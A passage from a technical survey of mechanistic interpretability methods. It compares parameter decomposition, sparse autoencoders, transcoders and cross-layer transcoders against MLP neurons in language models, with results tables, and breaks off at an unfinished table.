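This requirement is strict because a weaker one would allow useless solutions. For every training input, we could invent a component that produces the right output and mark all the others as unnecessary. Removing all the others together would then leave the output correct, but the components would just be a lookup table. VPD rules this out because some of the components marked unnecessary may stay on, and their contributions would ruin the output.

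The model had 67 million parameters and four layers, with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across the attention and MLP weights, and an average of 205 were necessary per token. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached about 12% of the way through training. The decomposition therefore captures a lot of the model's behaviour but is far from complete.

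When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only the MLPs, VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders with similar numbers of active units. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each MLP's output. When the training objectives matched, VPD no longer consistently gave a lower loss.

Giving VPD eight times as much capacity barely changed the number of subcomponents in use, which stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, whereas the number of live transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD therefore seems much less prone to splitting one thing into many fragments, although its subcomponents are pieces of weight matrices, not features.

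One case study examined how the model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". Two subcomponents of MLP output matrices were especially important. Removing one reduced the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other reduced it to 0.243, and removing both reduced it to 0.046. The model's predictions shifted towards other closing delimiters, so these subcomponents seem to help select the right type of bracket.

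This still doesn't explain how the neurons transform their inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly measured how often subcomponents that feed an MLP strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. In layer 0, most pairs interacted little, and many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. If this holds up, a researcher might be able to study an MLP in fairly small blocks. But layer 1 had many more interactions, and the measure doesn't test whether an interaction affects the output.

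### Limits of parameter decomposition

VPD only partly meets its own requirement, because removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents drastically changes the model's output. When the adversary searched for such combinations, the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predictions change, was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320.

It isn't clear how much of this is a flaw. An adversary can make small amounts of interference from many idle subcomponents add up, much as the worst-case bounds on storage allow for every overlap having the same sign. Demanding complete robustness might rule out good explanations, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

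Mechanisms also may not add up in the weights at all. Olah and colleagues consider an antipodal pair, stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where the model has to double both features. A single weight of 2 does this for both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4 instead of 2. It's debatable whether the shared weight is one mechanism or two. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar problem in some subcomponents, which did one job when their input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty on frequent use to encourage such subcomponents to split.

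Larger models have been difficult so far. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix from each of three models. An AI judge saw five examples, four of which activated the same component, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 |
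| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 |

ASPD learns a sparse dictionary of residual stream activations jointly with the weight components, and each latent switches one component on or off. It trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, which gives a more direct training signal than the model's final predictions. In a separate decomposition of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues traced a connection through the layer 7 MLP. A component of the input weights responded to contexts involving NBC, ABC and Fox, and interacted most strongly with a component of the output weights that responded to news more generally.

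ASPD scores better, but it drops VPD's requirement that unnecessary components be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that the requirement had mixed or negative effects. Dropping it also removes the protection against lookup tables. Because a sparse dictionary determines when each component is active, features that the dictionary splits or misses will probably affect the components too. The news example identifies two ends of a connection, but not the function that the neurons compute between them.

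Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can separate real connections from interference when the correct answer is known. Such a test would be particularly useful because interference weights are a major reason to decompose weights directly.

Another option is to train models whose weights are easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied weight-sparse transformers, in which most connections are absent. For only 12 to 31% of the weights, a language model could write a short description, accurate on new text, of when removing the weight changes the transformer's predictions. The share was lower in ordinary dense transformers.

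### When a method finds nothing

It is risky to infer that a model lacks a feature because a dictionary has no latent for it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games. They scored how well individual latents identified properties of the board, such as which piece is on a given square. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so someone who relied on the latents would have badly underestimated what the model represents.

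Probes can also help identify features that really are weak. On 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, even the probes did relatively poorly, and the dictionaries did worst on the same concepts, so the dictionary may not be the main problem there. But a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is absent, since the feature could be present in another layer or need a nonlinear readout.

Showing that a model lacks a mechanism is harder still. Searching one MLP for neurons that compute AB would fail in the two-layer example, even though the model computes AB perfectly. A small virtual weight doesn't rule out a connection, because real weights can be as small as interference weights. If removing one component has no effect, other components may perform the same function.

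Failing to find a feature is much stronger evidence that it is absent if the same method reliably finds comparable features known to be present. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a model has some feature, and our method never reports a feature that isn't there. If the method finds 98% of comparable features, failing to find this one lowers the probability to about 2%. If it finds only half of them, the probability is still about 33%.

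## Where sparse dictionaries are attached

A researcher can train a sparse dictionary on any vector inside a transformer, or on the step from one vector to another. The choice of site determines which kind of superposition the dictionary can help with. These are the single-layer options for GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents each:

| Dictionary | Input | Target | Weights | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
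| SAE on the residual stream | Stream, 768 dimensions | The same vector | 50 million | Bottleneck |
| SAE on neuron activations | Neurons, 3,072 | The same vector | 201 million | Neuron |
| SAE on attention outputs | 12 heads of 64, or 768 | The same vector | 50 million | Bottleneck |
| SAE on MLP outputs | MLP output, 768 | The same vector | 50 million | Bottleneck |
| Transcoder | MLP input, 768 | MLP output, 768 | 50 million | Neuron, by replacing the neurons |

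Each latent has one weight for every dimension it reads and one for every dimension it writes. A dictionary of 32,768 latents therefore has 32,768 × (768 + 768), or about 50 million, weights on the residual stream and 32,768 × (3,072 + 3,072), or about 201 million, on the MLP neurons. The neuron dictionary also has only about 11 latents per neuron, compared with about 43 per residual dimension. Matching that ratio would take 131,072 latents and about 805 million weights, sixteen times as many weights as the residual stream dictionary has.

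### The training objective

All of these dictionaries minimise the same kind of loss. If $t$ is the target vector and $\hat t$ is the dictionary's prediction, then

$$L = \lVert t - \hat t\,\rVert^2 + \lambda\,P(u),$$

where $P$ penalises active latents. For an SAE, $t$ is simply the input.

Bricken and colleagues used the sum of the latents' activations as the penalty $P$. Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation by the length of the latent's write direction. Without this factor, an SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every write direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

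Penalising the size of activations makes them too small. Suppose one latent, with a write direction of length one, represents a feature of strength $f$ with activation $u$. The loss $(f-u)^2 + \lambda u$ is lowest at $u = f - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9. Many newer dictionaries control the number of active latents instead. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of latents that exceed their thresholds.

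Sparsity has side effects however researchers impose it. If a latent for the word "lion" is active, a second latent for "starts with L" adds little, so training may keep the second one inactive. This is called absorption, and it makes the general latent unreliable. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest their dictionaries, cut absorption on a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B but lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

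The reconstruction term favours directions that vary a lot, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE in which 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction that barely affected the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations, instead of its input vector, used two latents for that direction.

### Autoencoders on single vectors

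An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything that earlier blocks have written and not erased, including features that several layers built together. It addresses bottleneck superposition at that depth. It doesn't show which block wrote a feature, or how that block computed it.

Shi and colleagues describe a circuit analysis by Marks and colleagues in which removing the SAEs' reconstruction errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuit therefore depended on information that the SAEs had not captured in interpretable features.

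An SAE on the MLP neurons reconstructs the vector $a$. Each write direction has one coefficient per neuron, so it shows which neurons jointly represent the feature, such as the 27 neurons with sizeable coefficients for Arabic script. This is the only dictionary in the table that shows neuron sharing directly. But it describes the activations, not how the neurons produced them, so it can't distinguish the layer that computes six ANDs from the layer that copies them.

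An SAE on the MLP output is easy to confuse with this one. $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. For example, if two neurons have the same write vector, activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output, and no dictionary trained on that output can recover which neuron was active. The SAE works in residual stream space and can separate features that overlap there, but it provides very little information about how those features share neurons.

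SAEs on attention outputs can show what information the heads moved, but not why the heads attended to particular positions. In Google's dictionary releases, these SAEs take as input the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, just before the linear map that writes them to the residual stream.

### Transcoders replace the computation

A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output:

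$$\hat m = W_{dec}\,g\big(W_{enc}\,\gamma(x) + b_{enc}\big) + b_{dec}.$$

A transcoder has the same form as the MLP it replaces, but it has many more hidden units and far fewer of them are active. In GPT-2 small, a transcoder with 32,768 latents has nearly eleven times as many weights as the MLP.

The main attraction is that connections between latents become simple. Suppose latent $i$ has activation $z_i$ and write direction $D_i$, and latent $j$ in a later layer reads along $r_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$, apart from the normalisation, is

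$$z_i\,(D_i \cdot r_j).$$

The second factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input. If this factor is 0.3 and latent $i$ has an activation of 2, the contribution is 0.6. With SAEs on the residual stream, an effect that passes through an MLP goes through up to 3,072 neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives as its motivation analysing circuits through MLPs in a way that doesn't depend on the input.

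Shi and colleagues note that this formula treats attention patterns as fixed, doesn't show that latent $i$ pushes latent $j$ over its threshold, and describes the model only as well as the transcoders do. The dot product $D_i \cdot r_j$ is also a virtual weight, so it can contain interference.

The four-neuron layer that computes six ANDs shows how a transcoder can differ from the MLP it replaces. Let $w_1$ to $w_4$ be the neurons' write directions. When only A and B are active, the first two neurons have activations of 1 and the layer outputs $w_1 + w_2$. A transcoder could have one latent per pair, such as $\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$ with the write direction $w_1 + w_2$. With at most two active features it would match the layer exactly, and it would need one active latent where the layer needs two active neurons. With A, B and C active, the outputs differ:

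| Active features | MLP output | Transcoder output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | $w_1+w_2$ | $w_1+w_2$ |
| A, B, C | $2w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4$ | $3w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4$ |

If three features are rarely active together, training does little to correct this. The transcoder clearly describes what the layer computes for typical inputs, but it doesn't show that the pairs share neurons, and it is wrong on exactly the inputs where that sharing causes interference.

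A skip transcoder adds a linear term, $W_{skip}$ times the MLP's input, so the latents don't have to reproduce the parts of the MLP that are roughly linear. This improves the reconstruction but also moves part of the computation into a dense matrix that someone still has to interpret.

### Several layers at once

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of latents for every layer. Each latent reads the MLP input at its own layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $u^{l'}$ is the list of latent activations at layer $l'$, the prediction for layer $l$ is

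$$\hat m^{\,l} = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{dec}^{\,l' \to l}\,u^{l'},$$

and the loss adds up the errors over all layers. The hope is that one latent can stand for a feature that several MLPs compute together, where separate transcoders would each need a piece of it. A CLT therefore targets neuron superposition within and across layers. It leaves attention unexplained.

A crosscoder does something similar for stored features. In the original "acausal" crosscoder, one set of latents reads the residual stream at several layers and reconstructs it at all of them. This addresses bottleneck superposition and avoids relearning a persistent feature at every layer, but a latent can use information from late layers to describe an early one. A weakly causal crosscoder prevents this by having each latent read one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*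 (2026) also distinguishes causal crosscoders, which predict later layers from earlier ones, and model-diffing crosscoders, which share latents between two models to compare them.

This sharing requires many more weights. With 32,768 latents per layer, twelve separate transcoders for GPT-2 small have about 600 million weights. A CLT with the same number of latents has about 2.3 billion, in 12 encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices, one decoder for each pair of layers it connects.

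The gap widens with depth because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers and 4,096 residual dimensions. A CLT for this model with 32,768 latents per layer has about 94 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the model itself. They reduced the time per training step by a factor of 2.9 by decoding only the active latents, but say the computation required still kept them from training anything larger.

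Crosscoders also take a lot of compute to train. Shi and colleagues report that on an 18-layer model, an acausal crosscoder reached a lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents, but at large scales it needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

### How practice moved from neurons to transcoders

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the neuron activations of the simplest model with an MLP because they saw no way to avoid working with activations. Earlier work had explained one-layer transformers without MLPs by rewriting them so that the hidden activations dropped out, but an MLP's nonlinearity makes that impossible. Bricken and colleagues also believed that the MLP layer used superposition to compute more features than it had neurons.

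One reason to use an SAE instead of a stronger dictionary-learning method is that an iterative search might recover features that the model itself can't access, while an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

By 2024 the aim was to scale up, and Templeton and colleagues moved to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly to save compute. They also expected the stream to reduce the problem of features spread over several layers, and they picked the middle layer because they thought it would contain interesting, abstract features. None of these reasons implies that neuron superposition was unimportant, although a residual stream SAE does not address it.

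Researchers next moved to transcoders because they wanted to trace circuits. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underappreciated how radical this change was. An SAE models a representation, so a poor one may be awkward to use but still describes what the activations contain. A transcoder models a computation, and it can be easy to read and match the MLP's outputs accurately while computing them differently.

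In 2025, Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to build its attribution graphs. Other groups soon built their own tools. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring dictionaries, the open Circuit Tracer library began with per-layer transcoders and later added CLTs.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, advised researchers to train transcoders instead of SAEs on MLP outputs. They gave the same advice to anyone planning to train SAEs on the residual stream at several layers, because SAEs at neighbouring layers of the stream learn very similar features, which wastes compute. SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different features.

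### What the open suites cover

Few researchers have the compute to train dictionaries for every layer of a model, so they mostly study the sites that published suites cover. The first Gemma Scope suite used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues.

| Release | Models | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B |
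| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | The same three SAE sites and transcoders at every layer; crosscoders over four layers; CLTs for 270M and 1B |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Includes transcoders with about 32,000 and 131,000 latents |
| Qwen 3 transcoders | Qwen 3 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Transcoders with about 164,000 latents |
| Separate CLT releases | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-8B-Base | CLTs with about 16,000 to 33,000 latents per layer |

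*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the broadest of these suites. Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents. The widest single-layer dictionaries have about a million latents and cover only the residual stream at four depths. The transcoders come with and without skip connections, and the crosscoders are weakly causal.

Neither Gemma Scope suite has SAEs on neuron activations. Someone who wants to see which neurons a feature uses has to train a new dictionary, or compare a transcoder's latents with the neurons one by one, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did.

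### Comparisons on the same model

McDougall and colleagues compared SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. They measured the share of variance each SAE failed to explain and how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector. The unexplained share was about the same at all three sites, but the rise in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream.

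Replacing an MLP output with an SAE reconstruction corrupts one block's contribution and leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, whereas replacing the stream itself corrupts everything that later layers read at that position. A 20% error therefore does more damage in the residual stream, but this doesn't mean that residual stream SAEs are worse.

SAEs on MLP outputs and transcoders are easier to compare, because both predict the same vector. Paulo and colleagues trained both on four models with 32 active latents per token. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model a description of each latent and asked which of 100 excerpts activated it. Half of the excerpts did, so guessing would score 50%.

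| Model | Score, SAE | Score, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoders did better on both measures in every model. Plain transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues trained only on Pythia 160M, scored 78.7% on interpretability but raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. Doubling the number of active latents should have reduced this increase, but it grew to 1.46% for the transcoder while falling to 0.79% for the SAE. So the lower loss seems to come from the skip connection, while most of the gain in interpretability doesn't need it.

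The interpretability scores are also for latents with different inputs. The SAE computes its latents from the MLP output, while the transcoder computes its latents from the MLP input, where features may be easier to describe. An SAE trained on the MLP input would have shown how much of the gain comes from this difference.

Earlier comparisons of plain transcoders with SAEs gave conflicting results. Shi and colleagues report that in the original transcoder paper, transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and that the gap grew with model size. But in *Gemma Scope* (2024), transcoders for Gemma 2 2B raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did at all six layers compared. *Gemma Scope* suggests several explanations, including that transcoders work less well on larger models or newer MLP designs, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, and that one of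 the two groups made an implementation error.

Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders beat SAEs on the same Gemma model. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because they used TopK instead of JumpReLU and didn't train a plain transcoder on that model. Anyone choosing between the two for fidelity alone should probably test both on the model they are studying.

McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders and found that CLTs generally gave sparser circuit graphs. On an example prompt for Gemma 3 1B, fewer CLT latents accounted for any given share of the influence on the prediction. A sparser graph is an advantage only if it also describes the model's computation accurately.

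### How much of the model a cross-layer transcoder captures

An attribution graph reproduces the model's activations exactly on its prompt only because it adds an error term at every layer and position for whatever the latents miss. Without these error terms, a model that ran entirely on CLT reconstructions matched the original's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

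The replacement score measures how much of the influence on a prediction runs from the prompt through latents, without involving an error term. Zhuo and colleagues averaged it over 100 prompts that Qwen3-8B-Base completed correctly.

| CLT design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK, same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
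| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence involved error terms, which nobody can interpret. A higher score would still not show that the latents follow the model's own steps, because the explanation is "first of all, an explanation of that substitute model" (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

### When the substitute takes a different route

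Olah built a simple case where a transcoder learns an incorrect latent. The transcoder is trained to imitate a model that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. The training data are random, except that one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, is repeated. The correct latents are $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and three of them must be active to handle $p$. A single latent that activates on $p$ and outputs $p$ is sparser, and the transcoder learned one even when $p$ made up only 5% of the data.

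The model doesn't treat $p$ specially, so this latent describes a mechanism that doesn't exist. Lowering the first coordinate of $p$ from 1 to 0.9 changes only the first output of the real model, but through the memorising latent it lowers all three outputs.

Differences like this show up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty for mismatched Jacobians, and the memorising latent disappeared. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, because neurons shared by several features also respond to changes unrelated to the active feature. Still, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, so the two mechanisms could differ considerably.

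Olah also points out that an ordinary transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every MLP. Similarly, a sorting algorithm that must match another's memory after each step can hardly be a different algorithm. CLTs loosen this limit because latents in the first layer can directly supply the output of a much later MLP.

Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed what can happen as a result. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, where each input is 1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, for example with

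$$\text{ReLU}(a - b - 1),$$

which is 1 only if $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent. It instead used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. The CLT therefore implies that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results, but the real network fails to produce the right answer when that connection is cut.

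The training objective encourages this shortcut. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds no penalty under TopK and little under the usual JumpReLU setup. The JumpReLU penalty depends on the combined length of all the write directions, so a latent that writes equally to 12 layers counts as about 3.5 times as long as one that writes to a single layer, rather than 12 times.

One reader objected that a single layer could compute this function, so the CLT's version might not matter. Lange and colleagues replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, which perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee. Their reply seems right for anyone who wants to predict the effect of an intervention or the model's behavior on unusual inputs.

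The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution of per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth. However, the two Gemma dictionaries came from different projects, so other training differences may partly explain the contrast.

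The active latents of a CLT don't always concentrate in the first layers. In the Qwen3-8B-Base CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues, the number of active latents peaked in layer 16 of 36 and was low in the last layers. The layers shared a budget that averaged 10 latents per layer, but the final layer had only 0.9. Latents from earlier layers supplied part of the late layers' outputs, which would be harmless if the late layers only strengthen existing features, but misleading if they compute new ones.

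Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a sign of this in the weights of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single MLP neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They call the result preliminary but think it suggests that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. However, a feature that really is spread over several layers wouldn't resemble any one neuron either, so we would also expect this correlation if CLTs worked as intended.

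Interventions on the original model are a better check. Researchers can change a latent's direction in the model and see whether the model's output shifts as the graph predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because a wrong account would tend to predict effects that don't appear. To catch skipped steps, the intervention has to target the intermediate layer. In the two-layer example, the CLT's predictions would still hold if researchers changed the inputs, but they would fail if researchers blocked the path between the two layers.

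## MLP neurons compared with learned dictionaries

Sparse dictionaries became popular because researchers thought neurons were a poor basis for explaining a model. Arora and colleagues challenged this view by tracing circuits through neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then argued that many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. Together, the two papers make a good case that researchers gave up on neurons too early, but neither rules out that features share neurons.

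### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues studied pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model should prefer "are" after the first and "is" after the second. Harder versions put another noun or a clause between the subject and the verb. The measure $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

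A circuit in this study is a set of nodes, each of which is one neuron, coordinate or latent at one token position. To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every node outside it at its average over the dataset. They then calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{circuit} - m_{none}}{m_{model} - m_{none}},$$

where $m_{none}$ is the measure with every node fixed at its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6 and $m_{none}$ is 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also fixed only the circuit's own nodes, which should remove the model's preference if the circuit contains everything relevant.

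The nodes were first chosen using integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients over several steps between two activations. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. The same gap appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

A rough calculation shows why the gap is so large. Suppose a single neuron determines the verb, and later layers respond only to that neuron's write direction. The circuit then has one node in the neuron basis, but the MLP output spreads the neuron's effect over all 4,096 residual dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. If the write direction is a typical random direction, keeping 80% of the effect requires roughly the 1,300 largest coordinates. With many neurons, the ratio of coordinates to neurons is smaller because the neurons share coordinates.

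Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, an attribution method that treats normalisation scales, attention patterns and the nonlinear part of each neuron as constants for a given input. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness.

RelP also made circuits of raw residual stream coordinates more faithful. It slightly improved circuits of latents from SAEs on MLP outputs, but not those from SAEs on the residual stream. When the researchers chose nodes without using the paired sentences, neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents per layer, and the circuits could include their reconstruction errors as nodes. Using wider SAEs on Gemma 2 2B made no significant difference.

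These results show that neurons were a much stronger baseline than earlier comparisons suggested, at least for this task. But the 200-neuron circuit only has to explain the model's choice between singular and plural, because fixing the other nodes at their averages preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The connections aren't simple either. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

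*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed agreement circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that they needed fewer neurons after the models had learned the task. The decline wasn't steady: in Pythia 1B, a circuit that was at least 50% necessary and sufficient took 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

### From Dallas to Austin

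A model can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a cross-layer transcoder to find these steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Attribution identified 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in the Claude study: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except states. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

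Rescaling one "say a capital" neuron alone could also change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions of this kind that were tested. This supports the idea that the model works through intermediate steps.

The case is weaker evidence that each neuron has one meaning. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and picked a steering strength for each group. Even among these neurons, one of the two in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

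### Why each sign of a gated neuron counts separately

The "say a capital" neuron plays this role when its activation is negative. Neurons in GPT-2 are never strongly negative, but Llama, Gemma and Qwen have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of its input:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{up}\cdot x.$$

In Gemma, $\sigma$ is the GELU. If $g = 2$, the activation is about 3.9 for $u = 2$ and −3.9 for $u = -2$, so a gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign. If $g = -2$, the gate is nearly closed, and the activation is within 0.1 of zero for either value of $u$.

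For large positive $g$, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so

$$a \approx gu = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

A gated MLP neuron's activation is strongly positive when the input lies along $w_{gate} + w_{up}$, and strongly negative when it lies along $w_{gate} - w_{up}$. If the two weight vectors have equal lengths, these directions are at right angles, so the neuron can detect unrelated things with its positive and negative activations. For example, one neuron in the agreement circuit is negative on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clear, but seem to involve Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to".

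Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each sign as a separate unit, which gives Gemma 3 4B 20,480 units per layer from 10,240 neurons. This seems reasonable, but it implies some neuron superposition. If both signs of every neuron had their own meaning, the layer would compute twice as many features as it has neurons. Each neuron's two features would also interfere like an antipodal pair. If $g+u$ and $g-u$ are both 4, then $u$ and the activation are both 0, and the neuron registers neither feature.

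### Thresholded neurons as a dictionary

An MLP already has the form of a dictionary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, took this literally and ran neurons through a standard set of SAE tests. They used the neurons either as they were or with all but the ten largest activations set to zero. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B:

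| Units | Variance explained | Probing | Description score | Separating confounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Ten largest neurons | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Neurons in a random model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The description score measures how well a written summary predicts when a unit is active. The last column measures how well removing a few units eliminates an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession.

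Neurons come close to the dictionaries on probing and descriptions, but no single version of them does so on every test. Keeping only ten neurons makes them easier to describe, but those ten explain just 16% of the MLP output's variance. Some of the tests are also not very informative. On probing, for example, neurons in a randomly initialised model beat the ten largest neurons of the trained one. Neurons did better than the SAE on absorption, scoring 0.000 against 0.087 (lower is better).

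One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and could interpret 14 neurons, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 SAE latents and 27 transcoder latents. These results support the title's claim of "nearly as interpretable" for SAEs, but transcoders did clearly better, mainly because they had more latents for surface patterns such as particular words. Small differences are weak evidence because there was only one rater and 50 units per group.

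Ye and colleagues treated a neuron as active only when its activation was positive. This leaves out about half of a gated neuron's strong activations, so neurons might have scored better in a test that treated positive and negative activations separately.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how much of what a transcoder learns is already in the neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have high cosine similarity, with the same sign, to those of a single neuron. The threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders they studied, these latents form a distinct cluster.

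A cosine of 0.7 between a latent and a neuron's direction is too high to be a coincidence. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, the best match between a random direction and 20,480 others would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08. But the latent isn't an exact copy, since about half of its squared length lies outside the neuron's direction.

They examined 13 open transcoders. This table gives the share of active latents that are neuron features in some of them, with a threshold of 0.7:

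| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
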